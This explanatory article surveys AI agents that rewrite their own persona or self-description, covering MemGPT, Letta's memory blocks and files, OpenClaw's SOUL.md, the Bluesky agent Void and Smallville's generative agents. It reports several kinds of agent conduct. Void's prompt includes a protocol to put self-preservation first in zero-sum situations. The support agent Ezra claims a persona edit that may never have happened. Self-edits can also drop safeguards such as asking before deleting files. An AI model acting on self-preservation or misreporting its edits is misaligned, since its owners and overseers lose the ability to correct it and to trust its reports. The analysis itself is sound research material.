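# AI Agents That Rewrite Their Own Persona and Self-Description

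## What it means for an agent to write its own description

Some AI agents keep a written statement of who they are, what they value and how they should behave, and read it before they act. This text is the agent's *self-description*. Some agents can also change it with their own tools, which makes it a *writable* self-description. MemGPT, a research system from 2023, kept this text in a labelled section of the agent's input. OpenClaw, open-source software for running an assistant on one's own computer, keeps it in a plain text file named SOUL.md.

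An agent's self-description is like a settings file, but the settings are sentences about the agent's character, and the agent that runs on them also drafts them. How much this matters depends on how a language model works after training.

### What a model has to go on

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends partly on its *weights*, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and partly on its *context window*, which holds all the text it can take into account when producing its next output. The *Context Constitution*, a document that the agent company Letta addresses to the agents running on its software, states that an agent knows only what its weights and context window contain.

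A model's weights change during training but not during ordinary use, so an agent that works out a difficult request today has to start over when the same request comes back tomorrow (Tablan, 2026, *Learning on the Job*). Model providers do release updates, but according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), they do so centrally, every few weeks or months, and not after each conversation. One reason is cost. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that do update their own weights after release, gives another reason, which is that every benchmark report and security review covers one exact set of weights, so a model that keeps learning loses that certification. Such models are still the exception. For the rest, *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes that if the weights stay fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input.

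The model's input has limited room. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that models recall details less accurately as the context window fills. Software therefore has to ration the space, commonly by replacing old messages with a summary. It does not do this to the *system prompt*, the text it puts at the front of the window every time it calls the model. Developers also train models to pay close attention to this text. A sentence in the system prompt is present on every call until somebody removes it, even if the software has dropped messages from earlier the same day.

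Anthropic defines an *agent* as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model requests an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. The software carries it out and adds the result to the window, and the model then decides what to do next. Some tools write files, so an agent can save text outside the window and load it later. In Anthropic's example, Claude played Pokémon over thousands of game steps, keeping tallies of its training progress and maps of the regions it had explored. After each reset of the window, it read its notes and carried on.

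### Four sources of an agent's caution

An agent's notes about itself differ from its notes about a game. Suppose an agent asks its user before it deletes a file. The habit could come from any of four sources, which are easy to confuse because the user sees the same polite question in every case.

| | Where it sits | What caution might look like there | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained character | The model's weights | A disposition to check before an irreversible step | The model's developer, by further training |
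| Fixed instructions | The system prompt | "Never delete a file without the user's approval." | Whoever builds or configures the software |
| Ordinary memory | Stored notes about facts and events | "On Tuesday the user had to restore a file I deleted." | The agent, in the course of its work |
| Self-description | Stored text that the agent reads as part of its input | "I am careful and ask before acting." | The agent's owner and, if it is writable, the agent |

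*Trained character* means the dispositions that training has put into the weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives one account of how they get there. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue, and to do that well it has to learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in them. During post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. On this account, post-training refines one of the many characters the model can already portray. Editing a file doesn't change that character, though it may change how much of it shows.

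The developer's fixed instructions and the agent's self-description are both text, and they often appear side by side. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes how the software writes its own sections on matters such as tool use and the handling of credentials, then adds the contents of the agent's files. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, so calling something part of the "system prompt" doesn't identify who wrote it. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group at Northeastern University, points out that the agent can edit any file in its workspace, including its operating manual. Only the sections that the software itself writes are strictly fixed.

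Memory is the hardest of the four to keep separate from the self-description. Designers have tried to do this by storing the two separately. The file list in OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* has one file for persona, boundaries and tone, another for the user's profile and a third for long-term memory. Letta's software likewise has a "human" section for facts about the user and a "persona" section for the agent's idea of itself. But a stored fact can shape what an agent does without entering the persona file. An agent that rereads the note about Tuesday's lost file may well become careful even if no sentence anywhere mentions carefulness. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), a paper on the governance of self-modifying agents, makes the related point that a reviewer can inspect everything in an agent's memory and still not know how strongly any of it will affect the next decision.

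Tallam's own scheme instead has five layers: pre-training, post-training, "self-narrative", memory and changes to the weights during use. The self-narrative layer includes both character files and role prompts. This grouping suits auditors because people can read, compare and restore both. It is less helpful for studying what happens when an agent writes its own description, because it doesn't distinguish a role prompt that only the developer can change from a character file that the agent rewrites.

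*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts of an agent unusually clearly. It simulates twenty-five agents on a grid where they need water to survive. Each has a fixed system prompt, a store of memories and two profiles listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One profile never changes, and the other starts as a copy that the agent may revise. Nothing in the simulated world enforces either profile, so an agent with a rule against attacking others can still attack them. This lets the researchers compare the *stated values* in an agent's self-description with its *conduct*, meaning what it does and says in its tasks. Ng and colleagues warn that the two may differ, and that either may not match whatever preferences training has left in the model.

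### One sentence goes round the loop

An agent that can rewrite its own description works in a loop. It reads the description, acts, interprets what happened, and revises the description, which it then reads on its next turn.

Suppose an office assistant's self-description includes the sentence "I am careful and ask before acting". Its user asks it to clear out a folder of old invoices. The software loads the description into the context window, so the agent reads it along with the request. The agent follows the description and asks three questions about which invoices to keep. The user, on the way to a meeting, replies "just sort it out".

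The agent has to *interpret* this, and several readings fit. The user may have been busy that morning, the questions may have been poor, the user may trust the agent with invoices though perhaps not with contracts, or the user may dislike questions. The agent settles on the last reading, which is also the broadest, and *revises* its description to say, "I act quickly because my user dislikes questions."

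Most of the apparent damage happened at the interpreting step. Some systems formalize this step as *reflection*, in which the agent draws general conclusions from its stored memories and saves them as new memories. In *MicroVerse*, an agent may change its profile only during reflection. The agent scores each new memory for importance from 1 to 10, and reflection begins once the total reaches a set threshold. The model then receives both profiles and a selection of the most important memories, and decides whether to revise.

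The assistant's new sentence mixes a claim about the user, which belongs with ordinary memory; a rule of conduct, which a developer might have written; and a statement about what the agent is like. It also leaves out the evidence. If the assistant had saved a memory entry such as "on Monday the user was in a hurry and told me to get on with it", it could have weighed that event against others in later turns. Instead, it will read a trait and a reason for it that looks settled.

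On Tuesday the user asks the agent to deal with some unused subscriptions. The agent reads the new sentence in its description and cancels four of them without asking. The user doesn't comment, perhaps because they are satisfied or perhaps because they haven't noticed yet. Their silence is consistent with the new description, and because the agent has stopped asking questions, it won't find out if the user would have welcomed one.

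Tallam writes the circle as an equation. Let $x_t$ be the whole state of the agent at time $t$, including its weights, its self-description and its memory. The agent receives a task $u_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which depends on both the task and the state. Its next state is then

$$x_{t+1} = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t)$$

where $e_t$ is feedback from the surroundings and $M$ stands for every process that can alter the state. The current state enters on the right-hand side twice, once directly and once through the action that it helped to produce. If the agent cannot edit its description, that part of $x$ simply carries over from one turn to the next. If it can, Monday's sentence helps to produce Tuesday's behaviour, and Tuesday's behaviour supplies the material for Wednesday's sentence.

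### Why rereading matters

Unlike a mistake in a single reply, a mistake in an agent's self-description is present at every later turn, including those when the agent considers whether to edit the description again. For example, an assistant that now describes itself as quick will read that description when it next considers an edit, and if the text influences its behavior at all, it may be quicker to make one.

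Rereading its own description can also keep an agent consistent. Letta's developers give the example of an agent that says it likes vanilla ice cream and writes this into its persona section so that it will give the same answer next time. Writing and rereading can therefore carry a small change further or hold a trait in place, depending on what the agent writes and how it interprets later events.

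A person can write "from now on I shall be more decisive" in a diary and stay indecisive, since they need not obey the diary or even reread it. Tallam emphasises that because human self-description is only loosely tied to behaviour, other people have time to notice a change, argue with it and hold the person to account. An agent, however, does not choose whether to consult its identity file. As Bau Lab's guide explains, the text is already in place when the model starts work. The agent also has no remembered past to compare with the file, apart from what other files supply. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default text for a new agent, includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh." Tallam concludes that such an agent's self-description is less like an aspiration and more like a constitution.

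Comparing the file to a constitution may overstate its force. Courts and officials enforce a constitution, but in *MicroVerse*, for example, nothing enforces the profile except the model's tendency to go along with what it reads. Tallam grants that post-training often outweighs shallow edits to a self-description, which is why a few lines of text do not usually override a model's trained safety habits. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly the file constrains the model, and the answer could differ between a sentence about tone and a sentence about when to ask permission.

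### Growth, drift or neither

Letta and the developers of OpenClaw expect an agent that revises its self-description in light of experience to grow, developing a character of its own beyond the one its model came with. Tallam expects *drift*, a change in stated values or conduct that builds up over many revisions. Each revision is reasonable when the agent makes it, but nobody approves the overall change. A third view is that training keeps the agent's character stable. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports experiments that support this view, in which a character trained into the weights persisted under pressure that easily broke one set by a system prompt.

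These views differ on what agents write when they are free to edit their own descriptions. If an agent keeps its trained character, it should mostly write that character back into the file. The views also differ on whether the text governs the agent's conduct. If it doesn't, neither growth nor drift in the file would matter much outside it. Finally, they differ on who made a given change. "I act quickly because my user dislikes questions" could be the agent's own conclusion, but the user could also have dictated it, or a stranger could have planted it in an email the agent read.

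## How agents edit a persona block or identity file

The persona block began as part of a solution to language models' limited context windows, which in 2023 could hold only a short conversation. Packer, Fang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *MemGPT* that GPT-4, then limited to about 8,000 tokens, had room for roughly 140 messages after a typical system prompt. An assistant used every day would soon lose the start of the conversation, including anything the user had mentioned there.

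### MemGPT and the model that manages its own memory

Packer and colleagues borrowed their solution from operating systems. A computer has a small, fast main memory and a large, slow disk. Its operating system moves data between the two so that a program can work with more data than main memory holds. In MemGPT, the context window serves as main memory and a database serves as the disk. The model moves data between them itself by calling functions, whereas in a computer the operating system does this for the program.

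MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. The *system instructions* describe the memory system and its functions, and the agent can't change them. A queue holds recent messages, and when it grows too long the software cuts or summarizes the oldest ones. The third part, the *working context*, is a scratchpad that the agent always sees and can edit. Outside the window, *recall storage* keeps the full history of events and *archival storage* holds any other text the agent saves, but the agent has to search both to read their contents.

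Two functions change the working context. One appends text and the other replaces one phrase with another. In one of the paper's examples, MemGPT suggests a chat about horror films and the user says they prefer romantic comedies. MemGPT then replaces "I watch horror movies." with "I like romantic comedies." Packer and colleagues present this as a correction to a fact about the user. But the sentence is in the first person, and nothing in an undivided working context marks whose taste it describes. An agent that rereads it later could mistake the preference for its own.

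The "human" and "persona" labels remove that ambiguity. The sentence about comedies is a fact for the agent to remember if it appears under "human" and a trait to act out if it appears under "persona". Letta, whose software grew out of MemGPT, traces the labels to the original chat agent.

The agent can make an edit whenever the model runs, and a run can be started by a user message, a login, a timer or a shortage of space. When the queue is nearly full, the software warns the agent that it will soon trim the conversation and that anything important needs saving. In the paper's example, the user has just explained an interest in Formula 1 and sailing with a few words about speed, thrill and adrenaline. MemGPT saves this passing remark as a "Key Personality Trait" because it was the latest thing the user had said.

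None of the paper's tests involved a change to the persona. The closest was a consistency test built on an existing set of conversations, in which each human writer had played one fixed character through five sessions. Packer and colleagues added a sixth session with a question about something from an earlier one, then scored the agent's answer by its overlap with a reference answer and by another model's rating. They gave the agent its character and instructed it to immerse itself in the role. A separate language model wrote the questions. The researchers instructed it to avoid any that the persona text could answer, which they counted as cheating, so the test measured memory of the conversations rather than use of the self-description.

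The remaining tests covered engaging conversation, questions about Wikipedia articles, and chains of lookups in which the answer to one query could be the key to the next. GPT-4 alone scored zero once a question needed three further lookups, while MemGPT running on GPT-4 handled chains of every length tested. These results are good evidence that a model can manage storage through function calls, but they show little about what happens to a character whose description the model manages in the same way.

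### The parts of a block and the tools that change it

Letta made each labelled section a separate object, called a *memory block*. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, a block has a label, a description of its purpose, a value (the text itself), a character limit and a read-only flag, which is off unless the developer turns it on. A persona block is a block with the label "persona". Letta stores the block in a database and copies its current value into the prompt each time it calls the model.

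Letta calls a block's description the main information an agent uses to decide how to read and write the block. According to the default description for a persona block, the block helps the agent "maintain consistency and personality". A developer who instead wrote "notes on how to become more useful" would be asking the same model for a different kind of edit.

With the read-only flag on, only the developer can change the text. Letta suggests this for material such as company policies, which agents should read but not damage. Developers can also overwrite a writable block with a script that supplies a complete new value. Letta warns that if a script and an agent write to the same block at about the same time, the later write replaces the earlier one. Several agents can share one block, and an edit by any of them then appears in the context windows of all of them.

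The agent itself has three main editing tools, which Letta's *Base tools* describes:

- `memory_replace` swaps one phrase for another. The agent has to supply the old phrase exactly, including the spaces, and the tool returns an error if the phrase occurs more than once.
- `memory_insert` adds text at a chosen line.
- `memory_rethink` replaces the whole value. Letta recommends it for condensing or reorganizing a cluttered block, and the other two for small changes.

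The risks depend on which editing tool the agent uses. An insertion leaves the old sentences unchanged, so a persona block can end up describing the agent as careful in one line and quick in another. A complete rewrite makes the model generate every sentence again, so it can alter sentences that nobody meant to change. A replacement changes only the phrase the agent specified, so it is the easiest of the three to check.

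### One edit from start to finish

Take the office assistant that decided its user disliked questions. Suppose it runs on Letta's blocks and the developer has given it an unusually small persona block of 120 characters. Before the edit, the block contains 71 characters:

```
label:        persona
description:  Who I am and how I work with people.
value:        I am an office assistant named Sam. I am careful
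              and ask before acting.
limit:        120
read_only:    false
```

The user replies "just sort it out", and the agent calls the replacement tool:

```
memory_replace(
  label   = "persona",
  old_str = "I am careful and ask before acting.",
  new_str = "I act quickly because my user dislikes questions."
)
```

The software finds one match for the old sentence, replaces it with the new one and saves the block. The 85-character value is now "I am an office assistant named Sam. I act quickly because my user dislikes questions." The tool checks that the old wording matches, but it cannot check whether the new sentence is true.

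On the next turn the software assembles the prompt again. Without the XML-like tags that Letta puts round each part, the section with the agent's memory looks like this:

```
persona
  description:    Who I am and how I work with people.
  chars_current:  85
  chars_limit:    120
  value:          I am an office assistant named Sam. I act quickly
                  because my user dislikes questions.
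```

human
  description:    Key details about the person I work for.
  chars_current:  37
  chars_limit:    5000
  value:          The user manages the office accounts.
```

After the edit, the block contains no trace of the old sentence. The agent can still see the tool call among its recent messages for a while. Once the software trims those messages, the agent can find the call only by searching its history, and with no record of the deletion left in its context, it has no particular reason to search.

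The claim about the user would fit better in the "human" block, where the agent could correct it without editing its own persona, but the agent has to choose the right block itself.

### What a size limit forces out

Later in the week the assistant wants to add a line to its persona: "I keep a list of every file I delete." With the line break, the block would grow to 123 characters, three more than the limit. MemGPT handed an edit that didn't fit back to the model as an error, and the model then had to find room. Suppose the assistant gets the same response. It turns to `memory_rethink`, the tool for condensing, and writes:

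```
I am Sam, an office assistant. I act quickly and list every
file I delete.
```

This version has 74 characters, so the agent cut much more than it needed to. It also dropped "because my user dislikes questions", the only remaining trace of why the agent became quick. Quickness now reads as simply part of Sam's character, without the reason that might have led the agent to reconsider it if the user later welcomed a question.

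A size limit determines how much text the agent has to cut, but the agent chooses what to cut. It is likely to drop reasons, dates and exceptions, since a rule still works from day to day without them. The persona blocks in Letta's examples have limits of 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, so a real agent would have to start cutting much later than Sam does. An agent that mostly appends would reach the limit sooner.

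### When another agent makes the edit

Editing memory during a conversation uses tokens and keeps the user waiting. Letta (2025) introduced *sleep-time agents*, under the heading "MemGPT 2.0", to do this work in the background. Turning the feature on creates two agents. Letta's *Sleep-time agents* explains that the primary agent talks to the user and can search past conversations, while the sleep-time agent has the tools for editing the primary agent's blocks. By default, the sleep-time agent runs after every five steps the primary agent takes, reads the new messages and writes its conclusions into the blocks. Letta advises against running it much more often, because each run uses many tokens and the added benefit shrinks.

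With this arrangement, one agent writes the persona and another reads it. If the office assistant had a sleep-time agent, that agent would reach the conclusion about questions without ever having spoken to the user, and the tool call would appear in its history, not the assistant's. On Tuesday the assistant would only read in its persona that it acts quickly.

The background agent has its own self-description. In a thread on Letta's forum called *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, a poster quotes the default text, which describes the agent as an expert in conversation memory that can consolidate memories, identify patterns in the user's behavior and make inferences. The poster complained that agents with this text were "kind of lazy" and asked Ezra, a support agent that runs on Letta, for something more forceful. Ezra's drafts instruct the background agent to save information by default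 and not to skip an update just because nothing important happened.

That advice may be sensible for meeting times and project deadlines, but for a persona block it would encourage revisions on days with little evidence to support them. At the user's request, Ezra also allowed the background agent to update its own persona as it finds better strategies. Such an update could change how often and how drastically the background agent rewrites the description of the agent it serves.

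### From blocks to files

Letta has since replaced this design for most purposes. In *Context Repositories*, Letta announced a version of its coding agent that keeps memory in ordinary files under git, a program that records every version of a developer's code. When an existing agent switches over, it loses its special memory tool and its blocks become files. According to Letta's *MemFS*, all Letta agents now use this memory filesystem, though Letta also lists Docker servers as an exception that stays on "legacy" blocks. Letta now marks the old read-only flag as deprecated in its developer reference.

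The persona block is now `persona.md`, a text file with a short header that gives its name and description. Developers can still supply a persona when they create an agent, and the software turns it into the agent's starting file, according to Letta's *Memory*. Letta's sample begins "I am a Letta agent" and adds that the agent improves with use. On every turn, the software loads `persona.md` and the other files at the top level of the memory folder into the system prompt. The agent edits `persona.md` with the same tools it uses for any document, and it can write a script to reorganize many files at once.

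Files in the lower folders stay out of the context window until the agent opens them. To save space, the agent can now move a paragraph from its persona to a reference folder instead of deleting it. The text survives, but the agent no longer reads it before each action. A reviewer who searched the memory folder for "ask before acting" would find the sentence and might wrongly assume that it still influenced the agent as much as before.

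Letta now calls background editing *dreaming*. According to its *Memory & dreaming*, users can have it start after a set number of steps or whenever the software compacts the context window. They can also teach the agent directly with the command `/remember`, although the agent decides where to store the lesson. An optional setting has the same agent review proposed changes in a second background conversation before they take effect, without asking the user for approval. This review could catch a clumsy edit, but a mistaken belief about the user is harder to catch because the reviewer reads the same memory as the agent that formed the belief.

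### OpenClaw's SOUL.md

OpenClaw also keeps the agent's self-description in a file, SOUL.md. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, this file goes into normal sessions and should cover voice and stance, such as tone, opinions, humor, boundaries and bluntness. Operating rules belong in a separate file, AGENTS.md.

OpenClaw's developers tell owners to keep SOUL.md short and not to turn it into a life story or a changelog. The file is therefore meant to describe the agent as it is now, not how it got that way. For stability, the developers recommend keeping versions of the file. They also cite OpenAI's advice to pin and evaluate a prompt instead of writing it once and forgetting it. That advice is harder to follow for SOUL.md than for most prompts because the agent can edit its workspace files, and an earlier evaluation may not apply to the edited version.

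The guide includes the "Molty prompt", a ready-made request that owners can paste into a chat to have the agent read and rewrite its SOUL.md. The new version should call for strong opinions, short answers and some humor, and allow swearing. The agent must also include one line word for word and delete every rule that sounds corporate, meaning any that could appear in an employee handbook.

The rule "Ask before deleting a client's files" could easily appear in an employee handbook. If the owner has put it in AGENTS.md, as OpenClaw recommends, the request doesn't affect it. If it is in SOUL.md, whether it survives depends on how the model applies the test. OpenClaw warns owners that personality is no excuse for sloppiness, but the text the agent receives doesn't include that warning. The finished file will sound like the agent's account of itself, although OpenClaw's developers chose most of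 the traits and the owner asked for them.

### Who writes, what sets off an edit, and what remains

The four designs differ most in what they leave behind for someone who later wants to know how a description changed.

| | Who can change the text | What sets off an edit | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | The agent | Any event that runs the model, including a warning about space | The event history in recall storage |
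| Letta's memory blocks | The agent, unless the block is read-only; a background agent; the developer | The agent's judgment, or by default every five steps for a background agent | The current text, the agents' message histories, and a field for the last user who updated the block |
| Letta's memory files | The agent, its background subagents and the user | A lesson the agent thinks will last, a `/remember` command, a step count or compaction | A git commit for every edit |
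| OpenClaw's SOUL.md | The owner and the agent | A request from the owner, or the agent's own decision | Earlier versions, if somebody keeps them |

Git gives the fullest record of these edits. In Letta's web app, a user can open the commit history and compare `persona.md` line by line with an earlier version. For the office assistant, this would show that the sentence about speed replaced the sentence about care on Monday, but not whether the user really disliked questions. The agent or a subagent writes each commit message, so the stated reason for a change is the same interpretation that led to it.

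An agent's own report of an edit is even weaker evidence. In *How does memory work in Letta?*, another thread on Letta's forum, Ezra lists its identity block as read-only and says that "Cameron" set it. A person then complains about Ezra's habitual "not just X, it's Y" construction, and Ezra replies that it is updating its persona block to avoid it. Ezra may have a second, writable block for such things, or the edit may never have happened, and readers can't tell which from the reply. A later message points out that Ezra had used the construction again.

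Ezra also says in that thread that its persona "has evolved through corrections", giving the example of Cameron adjusting the guidance on tone. An agent can see a change as its own development even when a person made it.

### Void, a long-running agent on Bluesky

Cameron Pfiffer's agent Void shows how these parts work together after months of use. Void uses Letta's blocks and posts and replies on the social network Bluesky, and it later began doing so on X too. Pfiffer backs up the agent in a public code repository. One backup, *Update void*, contains the complete prompt Void received on August 7, 2025. By then Void had more than 33,000 earlier messages in recall storage and more than 24,000 memories in its archive.

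Void's memory centers on three core blocks. `void-persona` holds its personality, `void-humans` holds general information about the people it meets, and `zeitgeist` holds its impression of the current mood on the network. Void had added or received many other blocks, including a list of known bots, a style guide, a set of "operational protocols", a block for hypotheses and a separate block for each user it was dealing with. Its general instructions are to keep all of them free of redundant information. The instructions also describe the ability to edit its long-term memory as part of what makes it "a sentient being", so that description is in Void's prompt when it talks about its own nature in public.

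The persona has much stricter rules than the rest. Void must ignore requests to change it from anyone except Pfiffer, and must use the replacement tool when Pfiffer does ask. The persona text warns that users will regularly try to modify Void's personality, and it requires Pfiffer's approval for changes in tone or outlook. The block also carried the read-only flag in August 2025, so the replacement tool would have failed even on a request from Pfiffer until Pfiffer lifted the flag. The instruction to use the tool may be older than the flag. void's README, which carries the note "void wrote this" and dates from October 2025 or later, still calls the block "the agent's evolving personality".

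The persona block seems to have been edited piecemeal. Two of its rules appear twice, word for word. In one line, Pfiffer is the only administrator, but another line implements a directive from a different person, also described as an administrator. A series of insertions could easily leave such flaws, whereas someone rewriting the whole block would probably have noticed them. Void wrote in its notes on its tools that it sometimes makes typing errors when it copies old text for a replacement. Repetition also took up space in the system information block, where two copies of one paragraph filled more than half of the text and only 26 characters remained before the limit.

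The lock protects only the block with the persona label. In the same prompt, the style guide and the operational protocols have no read-only flag, yet they contain plenty of self-description. The style guide describes Void as "Detached but Not Dismissive", with dry humor. The protocols include a rule to put self-preservation first in zero-sum situations. Another protocol, which Void records as a direct instruction from an ordinary user, is to watch for unauthorized changes to itself, such as a swap of its language model for Grok. Pfiffer may have approved some of these rules, and many entries name Pfiffer as their source. But the software enforced approval only for `void-persona`, so a new trait could enter through any other block.

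Many of the protocols include the name of the person who asked for them, and some include a date, though the block format requires neither. A reader can therefore trace the rule about Grok to a particular user, which would be impossible if Void had written only "I watch for unauthorized changes to myself".

Void also revises its memory when nobody is talking to it. Its README describes a *synthesis* mode, a periodic session in which Void integrates recent experience into its memory. The software attaches daily, monthly and yearly journals before the session and removes them afterwards, so they take up no room in ordinary conversations, but anything Void copies from them into a core block stays.

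Void's one safeguard against the results of its edits is a tool called `halt_activity`, which shuts it down. Void's instructions allow it to use the tool on Pfiffer's orders or if it notices "significant personality drift" that it can't fix otherwise. To notice drift, Void would have to compare its present description with an earlier one, but its prompt contains only the present one. The earlier versions are in Pfiffer's repository.

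## How generative agents derive a self-description from memories

In *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), the software keeps a long record of what each agent has seen and done. From time to time, a language model reads part of this record and writes a new paragraph about who the agent is. An agent can change this paragraph only by adding to the record, whereas Void and OpenClaw's agents each have a text about themselves that somebody can open and edit.

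Park and colleagues wanted characters that would behave believably in a game. They put twenty-five agents in Smallville, a small town in the style of *The Sims*, and ran them for two days of game time on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife and son. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece as a separate memory, in the same list as later everyday events such as eating breakfast. The researchers expected an agent's view of itself to evolve as it gained more memories.

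### The memory stream and the retrieval score

An agent's *memory stream* lists everything it has perceived, done or planned. Each entry contains a sentence in plain English and the times the software created and last retrieved the entry. Most entries are *observations*, such as "The refrigerator is empty."

An agent's full list of memories would not fit into the model's context window, and summarizing the list worked badly. Park and colleagues asked Isabella Rodriguez, an agent that works at the town's café, what it was passionate about. Given a summary of all its experiences, Isabella talked about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean, but it talked about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party when it was given a few well-chosen memories instead.

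To choose those memories, the software scores every entry against a *query*, a text that describes the current situation or question:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

*Recency* is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry. *Importance* is a rating from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up) that the language model assigns when the entry is created. *Relevance* is how close the entry is in meaning to the query. To measure it, the software turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1. The software puts as many of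 the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme, so its quirks matter outside Smallville too.

Suppose the office assistant Sam had a memory stream instead of a persona block. On Tuesday afternoon the software looks for entries that match the query "Sam's core characteristics". With made-up numbers and only four entries, the calculation looks like this, with each raw value followed by its rescaled one:

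| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sam is careful and asks before acting" | 72 | 0.697 → 0.00 | 6 → 0.83 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 1.83 |
| "The user told Sam to just sort it out" | 26 | 0.878 → 0.61 | 4 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 1.61 |
| "Sam cancelled four subscriptions without asking" | 2 | 0.990 → 0.98 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.55 → 0.75 | 2.73 |
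| "The printer is out of paper" | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The entry about the subscriptions ranks first, although the entry about being careful matches the query better. If only one entry fit, the model would have to describe Sam's character from the subscriptions alone.

Recency makes the difference here because rescaling turns the lowest raw value, 0.697, into 0, however close it is to the others. In Smallville, where two days passed, raw recency could not fall below about 0.79, yet the rescaled values still ran from 0 to 1. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency. If the software had last retrieved it one hour ago, the entry about being careful would have scored 2.83 and beaten the entry about subscriptions, which scored 2.71. A memory that the software often retrieves therefore stays easy to retrieve, whether or not it describes Sam well.

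### Reflection and the tree it builds

Retrieved observations record what an agent did, but the model may still draw poor conclusions from them. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a student agent, to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with. When Klaus had only observations, it picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor it met often but only in passing. When it also had reflections, it picked Maria, who shared its interest in research.

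The software produces reflections as follows:

1. It waits until the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day.
2. It shows the model the 100 most recent entries and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer. One such question was "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?"
3. It uses each question as a query and retrieves the matching entries, including earlier reflections.
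4. It asks the model for five high-level insights and for the entries that support each one. The model might conclude that Klaus is dedicated to research on gentrification, citing entries 1, 2, 8 and 15. The software saves this as a new memory with pointers to the entries it cites.

The question of which topic Klaus is passionate about presupposes that he has a passion, so almost any answer will attribute one to him.

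Reflections can cite other reflections, so they form a tree, with observations at the bottom and more abstract statements higher up. In the researchers' sample prompt, the statement that Klaus "enjoys reading a book on gentrification" is itself an earlier reflection. The observation behind it probably recorded only that Klaus was reading the book. The reflection at the top of the tree is that Klaus is highly dedicated to research. This is harmless for a student who spends hours on a research paper, but the model inferred both the enjoyment and the dedication from events.

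### How the summary reaches later prompts

The agent's self-description is a separate text, which Park and colleagues call the summary description. At regular intervals, the software queries the agent's memories for its core characteristics, its current daily occupation and its feeling about its recent progress in life. The model summarizes the entries each query retrieves. The software then joins these summaries to the agent's name, age and traits, and caches the result for reuse until the next refresh.

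The designer sets the traits. Eddy Lin, a music student, has the "innate traits" friendly, outgoing and hospitable, regardless of the day's events. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this short profile, which goes into every prompt, as the anchor of an agent's behavior. The summary combines fixed text with inference, and the agent receives both as one paragraph about itself.

The summary goes into the prompts that produce the agent's daily plan, its reactions to events, its side of conversations and its choice of where to go. Eddy's summary mentioned wanting to spend more hours on a new composition, and the model then wrote a plan that gave the composition four hours the next afternoon. The software saves plans in the memory stream, along with observations of the agent carrying them out. By that evening, Eddy's stream would contain plenty of new evidence of a devotion to composing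 for the next summary to draw on. Sam's persona block fed back into Sam's behavior in much the same way, but Sam had to edit the block, while Eddy's summary is drawn from memories of ordinary activity in Smallville.

### What the interviews measured

At the end of the two days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents to find out what each part of the software contributed. They wrote twenty-five questions about self-knowledge, memories, plans, reactions and reflections. Each of 100 participants watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its whole memory stream, and saw one question of each kind. For every question they ranked five answers from most to least believable. Four came from versions of the software with more or less access to the memory stream, and the fifth came from a crowdworker who had watched the replay and answered in the agent's voice. The researchers turned the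 rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings:

| Who answered | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full software | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Without reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 |

Removing reflections lowered the agents' score by 3.01 points, and removing plans as well lowered it by another 1.24. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memories. When asked one of the birthday questions, Maria without reflections did not know what Wolfgang might like, despite their many conversations. With reflections, Maria suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

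The test probably understates the value of reflection because every version answered from memories that the full software had collected. Even an agent that answered without access to its reflections had spent two days acting on them.

But believability is a poor guide to whether an agent's values stay the same. If an agent's memory stream showed that it had spent two days talking about literature, a participant who read it would probably find it believable that the agent loved literature, even if its biography didn't mention books. Nobody compared an agent's account of itself at the end with its account at the start. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes the team's later work as a move from believability to accuracy, which is a stricter standard, but the Smallville results predate that work.

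### Isabella takes up literature

Park and colleagues concluded from errors they noticed while the town was running that other agents' interests had shaped those of Isabella, an agent organizing the Valentine's Day party. Other agents kept suggesting ideas for the party, such as a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. Isabella rarely said no, even though the ideas did not match its interests or characteristics. When later asked about English literature, it answered, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" Park and colleagues suspect the cause was *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, because it seemed to make all the agents overly cooperative.

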